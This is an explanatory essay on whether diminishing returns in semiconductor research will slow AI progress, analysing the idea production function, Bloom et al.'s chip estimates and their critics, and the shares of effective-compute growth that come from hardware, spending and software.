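# Diminishing returns in semiconductor research and the future of AI progress

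## The question and the terms it needs

Semiconductor research is the work of improving computer chips and the processes and machines that make them. For decades from the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity called Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published version 2020) estimates that this doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

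Some people conclude from this that chip progress will become too expensive to continue and that AI progress, which depends on computing power, will end with it. Others reply that the outcome depends on how many times performance doubles each time research effort doubles. For chips, they say, that number was high enough for progress to speed up if AI systems running on better chips did the research. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised the funder Open Philanthropy, explained both views in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, and firmly favored the optimistic one.

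The pessimistic reading is often mixed with a worry about physical limits. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* says that by some measures the law has already stalled, and by others it will soon meet fundamental limits. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University made a similar argument in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a 2026 episode of Matt Turck's podcast, pointing to physical constraints such as the overhead of moving data in and out of memory. Rising research costs and physical limits are separate obstacles, and either can occur without the other.

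### Chips and the people who improve them

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Its basic parts are transistors, tiny switches that control the flow of electricity. More transistors let a chip perform more operations at once, and smaller ones shorten the distance signals travel, as Shivam explains in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*. Nvidia, whose chips run much of today's AI, fits up to 208 billion transistors in its flagship processors, according to Jacobs's *The microchip era may be ending*.

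Moore's law is an observation about the chip industry, not a law of nature. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years, which turned out to be about right. Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, which recounts this history, reports that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, conceded in late 2023 that the interval was closer to three years. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) also finds a definite slowing in the growth of transistor counts through 2025.

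For AI, the more useful measure is price-performance, the number of computing operations per second per dollar of hardware. It can grow more slowly than transistor density, for example if density doubles but the new chip costs 50% more. It can also grow faster, because engineers can improve chips without shrinking their transistors. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, cites the objection that much chip research goes into things like energy efficiency, so counting transistors understates progress.

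Several kinds of company do chip research. Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom are "fabless" firms, which design chips but do not make them. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that their manufacturer is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC. TSMC buys equipment from specialists, above all the Dutch firm ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. In 2023 Shulman put Nvidia's AI chip design workforce in the low tens of thousands and TSMC's workforce at more than 70,000. A better design can raise performance on an existing production line, but smaller transistors generally need a new manufacturing process as well, so a measure of research effort that covered only the designers would leave out much of the cost.

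### How research effort becomes progress

Economists relate research to technology with an equation that they call an idea production function. The version that most of the AI literature uses goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, which could be transistor density, price-performance, or the efficiency of AI software. S is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall scale. Most of the argument depends on the exponents λ and β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the equation in this form. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an equivalent form with both sides multiplied by A, so the left side is the absolute change in the technology and the last exponent is 1 − β.

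The left side is a percentage rate, a choice that has been much disputed. Clancy gives the example of corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That was 1.5% growth when the yield was 100 bushels, but only 1% at 150. The output of research therefore held steady in bushels but fell by a third in percentage terms. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because growth theory does, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are a natural choice for Moore's law, which is about doublings.

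Bloom and colleagues measure research effort, S, by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In Clancy's example, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending quadruples, but research effort is 1,000 effective researchers in both years. Unlike a headcount, the measure includes laboratory equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less talented recruits if they are paid less.

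Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by S, or the percentage growth per effective researcher. In the simplest growth models this ratio is constant (λ is one and β is zero), so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. Eight times as many researchers would produce eight times the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested whether research productivity is constant and rejected that assumption in nearly every field they examined.

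The duplication parameter, λ, describes how the rate of progress changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 1/2, because some researchers repeat others' work. The value of λ is not settled. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 as a benchmark, partly because their wage adjustment already allows for lower average talent, and they also report results for λ = 3/4. They suspect that λ is lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, since a field that doubles in a year has less time to divide up the work.

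The difficulty parameter, β, describes how fast the easy ideas run out. Each idea can be found only once, as Tadepalli observes, and researchers tend to find the easy ones early. If λ is 1 and β is 1/4, a technology that has become 16 times better needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If β is 1, it needs 16 times the effort. Any positive β means diminishing returns, so knowing that returns diminish is of little use without an estimate of β.

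*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls the ratio of these two exponents, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. The ratio is easy to interpret when growth is steady.

### Falling productivity with high returns

Suppose a technology grows at a constant percentage rate while research effort grows at its own constant percentage rate. The left side of the equation is then fixed, so the right side must be fixed too, and the growth of S^λ has to cancel the shrinking of A^(−β) exactly:

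λ · (growth rate of S) = β · (growth rate of A)

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · (growth rate of S) = r · (growth rate of S)

On a steady path, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is 4, research effort that grows by 5% a year sustains technology growth of 20% a year.

The pessimistic reading of the chip record rests partly on confusing r with research productivity. Two hypothetical technologies show the difference. Research effort doubles every eight years for both, but the fast technology doubles every two years and the slow one every 16. After 24 years they compare as follows.

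| | Fast technology | Slow technology |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in research effort | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Improvement in the technology | 4,096-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Growth rate | unchanged | unchanged |
| Research productivity | one eighth of its starting value | one eighth of its starting value |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 4 | 0.5 |

Research productivity has fallen by the same factor in both technologies, yet each doubling of effort yields four doublings in the fast technology and half a doubling in the slow one. On a steady path the growth rate is constant, so research productivity must fall exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever the value of r. A large fall in research productivity therefore shows that research effort rose a lot. Judging whether the research was worth the effort also requires looking at how much the technology improved.

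Dividing one growth rate by the other is a crude way to estimate r, and Erdil and colleagues recommend it only for rough calculations. It can mislead when growth has not been steady, or when the data on research effort leave out something that mattered, such as discoveries in a neighbouring field. Better data on steady growth would still reveal only the ratio λ/β, not λ or β alone. An r of 4 could come from λ = 1 and β = 1/4, or from λ = 1/2 and β = 1/8, and the two cases look identical while effort grows smoothly. If research effort suddenly jumped eightfold, progress would at first run eight times faster with λ = 1 but only 2.8 times faster with λ = 1/2. History contains few jumps of that size, so using r to predict the effect of a sudden, large increase in AI researchers requires extrapolation.

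The equation is also a modelling choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* tries an alternative in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort and ideas do not get harder to find as the technology advances. Such forms may be hard to tell apart over a few decades of smooth growth, but they can differ greatly outside that range.

### Stall, slowdown, steady growth and acceleration

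Discussions of diminishing returns tend to run together several outcomes that have very different consequences.

In a stall, the technology stops improving, or improves so little that the gains no longer matter. The diminishing returns that β describes do not cause a stall by themselves. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation explicitly, and their solution implies that A^β grows linearly without limit if research effort stays constant. A stall requires either that research effort dwindles away because nobody will pay for it, or that technology reaches a physical limit, which the equation does not include.

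A slowdown is a fall in the percentage growth rate while the technology keeps improving. It happens if research effort stops growing. Suppose that the fast technology in the table has λ = 1 and that its research effort stops growing in year 24. Its growth rate then takes about eleven and a half years to halve. The technology improves 16-fold in that time, compared with about 55-fold if effort had kept growing. The slow technology's growth rate halves over the same period, but the technology improves by only about 40%. If effort keeps growing at a lower rate, the slowdown is milder, because the technology's growth rate settles towards a lower steady rate. Bloom and colleagues compare the need to keep increasing research effort to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which one has to keep running to stay in the same place.

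Steady growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, like Moore's law in its best decades. It can continue while research productivity falls steeply, as long as research effort rises fast enough to compensate. Clancy gives this as the reason that falling productivity need not mean slower technological progress. With human researchers, steady growth does not require an r above one. The slow technology in the table grows steadily with an r of one half because its supply of researchers grows for reasons unrelated to the technology.

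Acceleration means that the percentage growth rate itself rises. A burst of hiring can cause this for a while. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) defines explosive growth as a rate that keeps rising. In the idealised equations, the technology reaches infinity in finite time, a sign that some real constraint would have to limit growth before then. An r of one separates fading from accelerating progress only when the technology supplies its own researchers. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), progress under full automation fades if r is below one, holds steady at one and accelerates above it.

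The question is whether diminishing returns in chip research will stop progress in AI, as opposed to slowing it or stopping progress in chips. If the chip industry took four years over each doubling instead of two, its customers would be seriously disappointed, but chips would still be improving.

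## How much of AI progress comes from better chips

AI developers can increase effective compute by spending more on hardware, by buying chips that do more operations per dollar, or by using software that needs fewer operations for the same result. These factors multiply:

effective compute = hardware spending × price-performance × software efficiency

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), gives round figures for annual growth over the past decade: 2.5-fold for investment in computing hardware, 1.5-fold for compute per dollar and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplied together, these make 11.25-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold.

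Because these growth rates multiply, we can compare their contributions by adding their logarithms. The base-10 logarithms of 2.5, 1.5 and 3 are 0.40, 0.18 and 0.48, which sum to about 1.05. Chip improvement contributes 0.18, or about a sixth of the total. It accounts for nearly a third of the growth in physical compute, which excludes software.

### The latest rates

The growth rate of physical compute depends on whether one counts all the chips in the world or only the new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that total available capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles every seven months. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, uses this doubling time. However, the average includes 2023, when the quarterly additions to capacity grew about sixfold a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the additions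 have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If they continue at that pace, growth of the total will settle at the same 2.5-fold rate.

AI chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. The data cover only 12 quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown about 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The faster recent growth may therefore be partly due to a single generation of chips.

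Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on AI chips grew about 1.68-fold a year. The quarterly sales data give a similar rate. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI priced rose from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 1.76-fold a year.

The software rate is much less certain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is two to 22 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of equal estimated capability and finds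 a median of about tenfold, but individual estimates run from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper treats the method as quite unreliable.

Falling AI prices overstate software progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Threefold a year seems a reasonable central estimate for software, though twofold or sixfold would not be surprising.

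| | Growth per year | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 1.68× | 0.225 | about a quarter |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.173 | about a fifth |
| Software efficiency | 3× | 0.477 | just over half |
| Effective compute | 7.5× | 0.875 | |

On these figures, better chips account for 44% of the growth in newly bought physical compute and about 20% of the growth in effective compute. Their share of effective compute growth would be 25% if software efficiency only doubled each year, and 15% if it rose sixfold.

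Chips account for a smaller share of progress in older Epoch AI figures that circulated in 2026. These figures combine the seven-month doubling of total capacity with hardware improvement of 37% a year and software improvement of 110%. If both percentages are ordinary annual rates, chips account for about a quarter of the growth in physical compute and about a sixth of the growth in effective compute. The 110% is most likely a continuously compounded rate, since the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, which would make it the same threefold gain as above. If the 37% is also a continuous rate, it corresponds to 45% a year, and the chip share of effective compute is still about a sixth.

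The largest training runs depend less on chip improvement, because developers have also used more chips in each run and made the runs longer. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Better chips account for about a quarter of that growth, or a seventh when software improvements are also counted.

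All these shares are based on peak arithmetic speed, which may understate chip designers' progress. Chips also need memory and fast connections to one another, especially to run AI agents on long tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that gap persists, the arithmetic figures understate how much hardware contributes to running agents, which AI companies increasingly sell.

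### If chips stopped improving tomorrow

Without the 1.49-fold annual gain from chips, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year instead of 7.5-fold, if spending and software progress continued as before. AI would still advance, but progress that now takes four years would take five. The loss would compound, so after ten years effective compute would be about 1/54 of what it would have been with better chips.

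But spending might not continue as before if chips stopped improving, because every doubling of computing capacity would then require twice the electricity. Epoch AI notes that the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, about as fast as performance per dollar. AI data centers already had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

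If chip technology stopped improving, competition would probably still lower prices somewhat, because Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips. In late 2025, according to Epoch AI, the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while Google got about 3.6 trillion per dollar from one of its own chips, which it buys at close to production cost. Competition could keep lowering the price of computing for some years, but only until the margins were gone.

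### Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long

The weakest assumption in the calculation above is that companies can keep raising their hardware budgets by about 70% a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Some of this money goes to things other than AI. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending across the AI industry is close to $1 trillion a year and expects that a faster buildout would require "dramatic economic changes".

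Spending of $1 trillion that grows 1.68-fold a year would reach about $13 trillion in five years, roughly two-fifths of current annual US output. At the 2.5-fold rate that Genewein and colleagues report for the past decade, it would reach $98 trillion, most of current world output. Very fast economic growth driven by AI could make more spending possible, but without it, spending growth has to slow within a few years.

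In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to keep building. On November 5, technology stocks had their worst day in a year. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

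Individual AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. But a developer's share cannot exceed 100%, so over a longer period its compute growth also depends on how fast the total grows.

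When spending growth slows, chips and software account for a larger share of the remaining growth. In the table, price-performance growth stays at 1.49-fold and software growth at threefold.

| Annual growth of hardware spending | Growth of effective compute per year | Chips' share of physical compute growth | Chips' share of effective compute growth | Software's share of effective compute growth |
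|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (recent rate) | 7.5× | 44% | 20% | 55% |
| 20% | 5.4× | 69% | 24% | 65% |
| 3% (in line with the economy) | 4.6× | 93% | 26% | 72% |
| None | 4.5× | 100% | 27% | 73% |

Once budgets grow no faster than the economy, nearly all growth in physical compute comes from better chips. Their share of growth in effective compute rises much less, to about a quarter, because this calculation assumes that software progress continues at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At a fourfold annual decline, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

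### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

Software progress may also slow if compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that it would. The paper measures AI capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the agent completes with 50% probability. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

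In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency follows the idea production function, but with an unusual choice of research effort: the only input is the compute that developers use for experiments. On a steady path, software then grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute. This gives

growth of time horizon = ε · (growth of training compute + r · growth of experimental compute)

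where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If training and experimental compute both grow in line with a developer's total research compute, the time horizon grows in proportion to that total. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This proportionality requires ε to stay constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope, over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the test covered only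 two model families. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard it as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast assumes that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that computing per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. AI agents would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

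The delays depend heavily on how time horizon grows with compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the gains from extra compute to shrink as models grow, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. Halving compute growth then cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast depends most on the assumption that software research is limited by experimental compute, which rules out the main way AI could keep improving quickly despite a compute slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast would fail if AI researchers could improve software quickly with the chips they already had. The forecast also starts from a fairly slow trend. In the METR data that Tadepalli uses, the time horizon was doubling every four to seven months by 2026. With a faster trend, AI would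 pass more of the milestones before spending slows. On the other hand, the model covers only a slowdown in spending, and the delays would be longer if chips also stopped improving.

### Software gains that need growing compute

Software progress may also depend on compute for a reason unrelated to experiments. Suppose a new algorithm needs half as much compute as the old one in a small model but a hundredth as much in a very large one. As developers build larger models, measured software efficiency rises even without further inventions. Ho and colleagues warned of this problem and noted that no efficiency gain as large as the total they extrapolated, about 22,000-fold, appears directly in their data.

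Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that 22,000-fold gain came from. They removed common improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch to a newer type of neural network, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

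Gundlach and colleagues found the larger gains when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that transformers replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher level. When they extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023, the move to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

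That is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also covers only the initial training on text, and only up to 2023, so it leaves out much of what developers have done since to make models reason and act as agents. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to treat the threefold rate of software progress as independent of chips and spending.

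At recent rates, software efficiency doubles about 1.2 times for each doubling of newly bought compute. If compute growth alone drives software progress at this ratio, better chips account for roughly 44% of growth in effective compute, rather than the 20% they contribute directly, because they also cause part of the software progress. If chips then stopped improving while spending kept growing, effective compute would grow 3.1-fold a year, and four years of progress at the current rate would take about seven years, instead of the five implied by the 20% share.

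If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving, effective compute would still grow about 2.4-fold a year, and all of that growth would ultimately come from better chips. This is an extreme case, because people also find better algorithms by thinking, and a developer can keep running new experiments on a fixed stock of chips. But AI would depend most on chip research if budgets levelled off.

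## What the chip research data show

The semiconductor case study by Bloom and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on the returns to chip research. Its figures imply that these returns were very high, even though the study is a standard example of research getting harder.

### What the study measured

The study compares growth in transistor counts between 1971 and 2014 with growth in research effort. The economists assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout. They express this as growth of 35% a year, a continuously compounded rate equal to 41% from one year to the next. Some people already thought Moore's law was slowing. A slowdown would have strengthened the finding that research productivity fell, but it would also mean that r was lower than the constant rate implies.

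The measure of research effort is the combined research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. The firms include Intel, Samsung, Motorola and Texas Instruments, as well as some that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out forgotten firms would have understated early research and overstated its growth. In 1971, three years after its founding, Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the total.

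Many of these companies did research on much more than chips. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, the economists used the share of the company's patents in the semiconductor class to estimate how much of its research spending went to chips. They counted all research spending by specialists such as Intel. They used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage of skilled workers.

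On this measure, research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell at the same rate, halving about every ten years.

### Rejecting constant productivity does not predict a stall

Bloom and colleagues were testing the assumption that research productivity is constant. If that had been true for chips, 18 times as many researchers would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, and transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Research effort in most of their case studies doubled every 10 to 15 years, so they argue that for productivity to be constant, a better measure of progress would have to show the growth rate doubling that often too.

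Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, observes that the paper is known less for this test of growth models than for the striking finding that improvements keep taking more research. The test rejects only a β of exactly zero. Chips with a β of 0.05 would also lead to that rejection, and their r would be 20 if λ is one.

The chip figures provide an estimate of r. At the assumed rate, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts. Dividing the growth rates gives the same answer:

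r = 35% / 6.8% ≈ 5.1

If λ is one, β is about 0.2, the value Bloom and colleagues report. If λ is 3/4, β is about 0.15.

If the industry had stopped expanding its research in 2014, the doubling time for transistor counts would have lengthened from two years to four over roughly the next 15 years, assuming λ = 1. Counts would have grown about 35-fold in that time, compared with about 160-fold on the old trend. Chip buyers would have noticed the slowdown, but physical limits aside, counts would have kept growing.

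### Chips had much better returns than other fields

The same study estimated β for several other fields. The table converts these estimates to r, assuming that λ is one. Crops have ranges because their estimates depend on whether research effort includes work on crop protection, such as pesticides, or only work on better seeds.

| Field | Annual change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
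| Chips (transistor counts) | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Publicly traded US firms (four measures of growth) | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

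These figures are from September 2017. The published version gives a β of 3.1 for the whole economy, or an r of about 0.32. Either way, doubling research across the economy raises productivity by only about a quarter, whereas doubling chip research multiplied transistor counts by more than 30.

Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any field in the table. The only result that looks better is for cotton when crop protection research is included, where research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. That seems weak evidence that cotton research has increasing returns, since its productivity fell when only seed research was counted.

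Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to research effort, which grew faster in semiconductors than in any other part of the economy. Demand for better chips was growing so fast that companies found it worth paying for the extra research.

The fields are harder to compare than the table suggests because they measure progress in different units. A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily worth twice as much to its buyer. If usefulness grew with the square root of the transistor count, its growth rate would be half that of the count, and r would be about 2.5 instead of 5.

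Total factor productivity in semiconductor manufacturing, which is output relative to all the labour, capital and materials used, is a measure closer to economic value. It gives a lower r, though still a high one. From 1975 to 2011, research productivity on this measure fell by a factor of between 5 and 13, depending on which firms' research the economists counted, according to a summary of the published results by Bloom and colleagues. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, report a β of about 0.3 for this measure under two ways of adjusting for wages. That makes r a little over 3, about ten times the economy-wide figure.

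The estimate that r is 5 uses transistor counts, but price-performance matters more for AI. If price-performance grew by 28% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, r for price-performance would be about 4.

### Why an early draft found a 78-fold rise

In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 78-fold since 1971 ("more than 75 times" in the abstract). By September they had lowered the figure to 18-fold, which they kept in the published version. The revision raised the implied r from about 3.5 to about 5.

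| Version and research counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017, main estimate | 78-fold | 3.5 |
| January 2017, more chip firms and equipment makers | 89-fold | 3.4 |
| January 2017, fewest firms and no equipment makers | 25-fold | 4.7 |
| September 2017, main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| September 2017, less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 4.6 |
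| September 2017, only the semiconductor share of every firm's research | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| September 2017, Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.6 |

The main reason for the change appears to be that the early draft left out large companies that were already doing chip research in the 1970s. The draft lists 15 of them, including AT&T, IBM, Hitachi, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba, and explains that the economists were using patent data to work out how much of each company's research was on semiconductors. Unni Pillai, an economist who helped assemble the data, had warned that leaving out firms like AT&T and IBM might slightly overstate the growth of research.

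Intel's share of the industry's 1971 research spending fell from 2.7% in the January draft to 0.4% in the September version. Unless the estimate of Intel's spending changed, the estimate of total chip research in 1971 must have grown roughly sevenfold. The estimate for 2014 grew much less, so the estimated rise in research from 1971 to 2014 shrank.

The later figures are more credible because they cover the early industry better. The figure for Intel alone is weak evidence of returns in the industry, since Intel was a tiny startup in 1971 and its research budget grew along with the company.

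Choosing between the 18-fold and 8-fold estimates is harder. The 8-fold estimate counts each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. This narrower measure makes sense for transistor density. But much of Intel's other research probably went into designing better processors, which matters for price-performance, so the broader 18-fold estimate may suit AI better. Across the industry-wide measures, r ranges from 3.4 to 7.3, and about 5 is a reasonable central estimate.

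### What counts as an idea

In a long 2021 critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, the independent writer Alexey Guzey and four co-authors object first to how Bloom et al. define an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors added each year grew more than a million-fold while research effort grew only 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period.

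Critics also complain that the paper changes its definition from field to field. It uses percentage growth for chips but additional years of life for medicine, matching each field's past pattern of growth. This choice keeps measured output roughly constant, so research productivity depends almost entirely on how much research effort has grown.

The economists replied in September 2021, and Guzey and colleagues printed the reply with their essay. In it, the economists concede that ideas have no natural unit and say this is why they study exponential growth. They add that if a field achieves only linear growth while its research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

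The critics are right that the study does not show whether ideas, in the ordinary sense, are getting harder to find. This does not affect r, which compares doublings of transistor counts with doublings of research effort and can be calculated without counting ideas.

Guzey and colleagues also argue that studying a single technology cannot settle whether ideas in general are getting harder to find, because new technologies replace old ones. A study of vacuum tubes, for example, would have missed the transistor. For chips, this objection matters only over the very long run. If something better replaces silicon transistors, returns in computing could be higher than a study of silicon suggests, but a forecast for the next decade cannot rely on such a replacement.

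### Corrections to the research count mostly raise r

The critics' other main objection is that the 18-fold rise is not robust. They show how four corrections could wipe it out:

1. Counting only semiconductor research at every firm reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold. This is the study's own narrow measure.
2. Semiconductor research now also covers solar cells, sensors and other products. If only half of it still concerns transistor density, the rise falls to 4-fold.
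3. The most gifted engineers may have moved to software. If the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, and this cut ideas per person to a quarter, research effort has not risen at all.
4. Older and more bureaucratic firms may get half as much out of each researcher. Research effort would then have fallen by half.

The exercise by Guzey and colleagues implies that the research needed to double transistor counts stayed constant, which they call extremely unlikely. They offer the exercise only to show how much the estimate leaves out.

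Each of these corrections raises r. If research effort rose 8-fold, r is about 7, and if it rose 4-fold, r is about 11. If effort had not risen at all, r would have no finite value, because transistor counts would have doubled more than 20 times without any extra research. Anyone who distrusts the 18-fold figure for these reasons therefore has less reason to worry about diminishing returns in chip research.

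The corrections are not equally convincing. Patent data support the first. The factor of two in the second is a guess, though the direction is plausible. The third relies on studies of mathematically gifted American youths. Those in the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those near the bottom of the top 1%, but this does not show that the typical chip researcher of 1971 came from that top group. In their reply, the economists ask whether anyone believes that the quality-adjusted number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

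Whether to make the fourth correction depends on what one wants to predict. If bureaucracy has made chip companies less productive, ideas may be no harder to find than before. But new researchers who join the same companies will face the same bureaucracy, so a forecast of what they will achieve should leave its effects in r.

### Falling researcher quality

The wage adjustment captures differences in talent only if pay reflects them. Guzey and colleagues object that pay varies much less than ability. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak earned about $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree. When someone like him leaves for another industry, wage-adjusted spending hardly reflects the loss.

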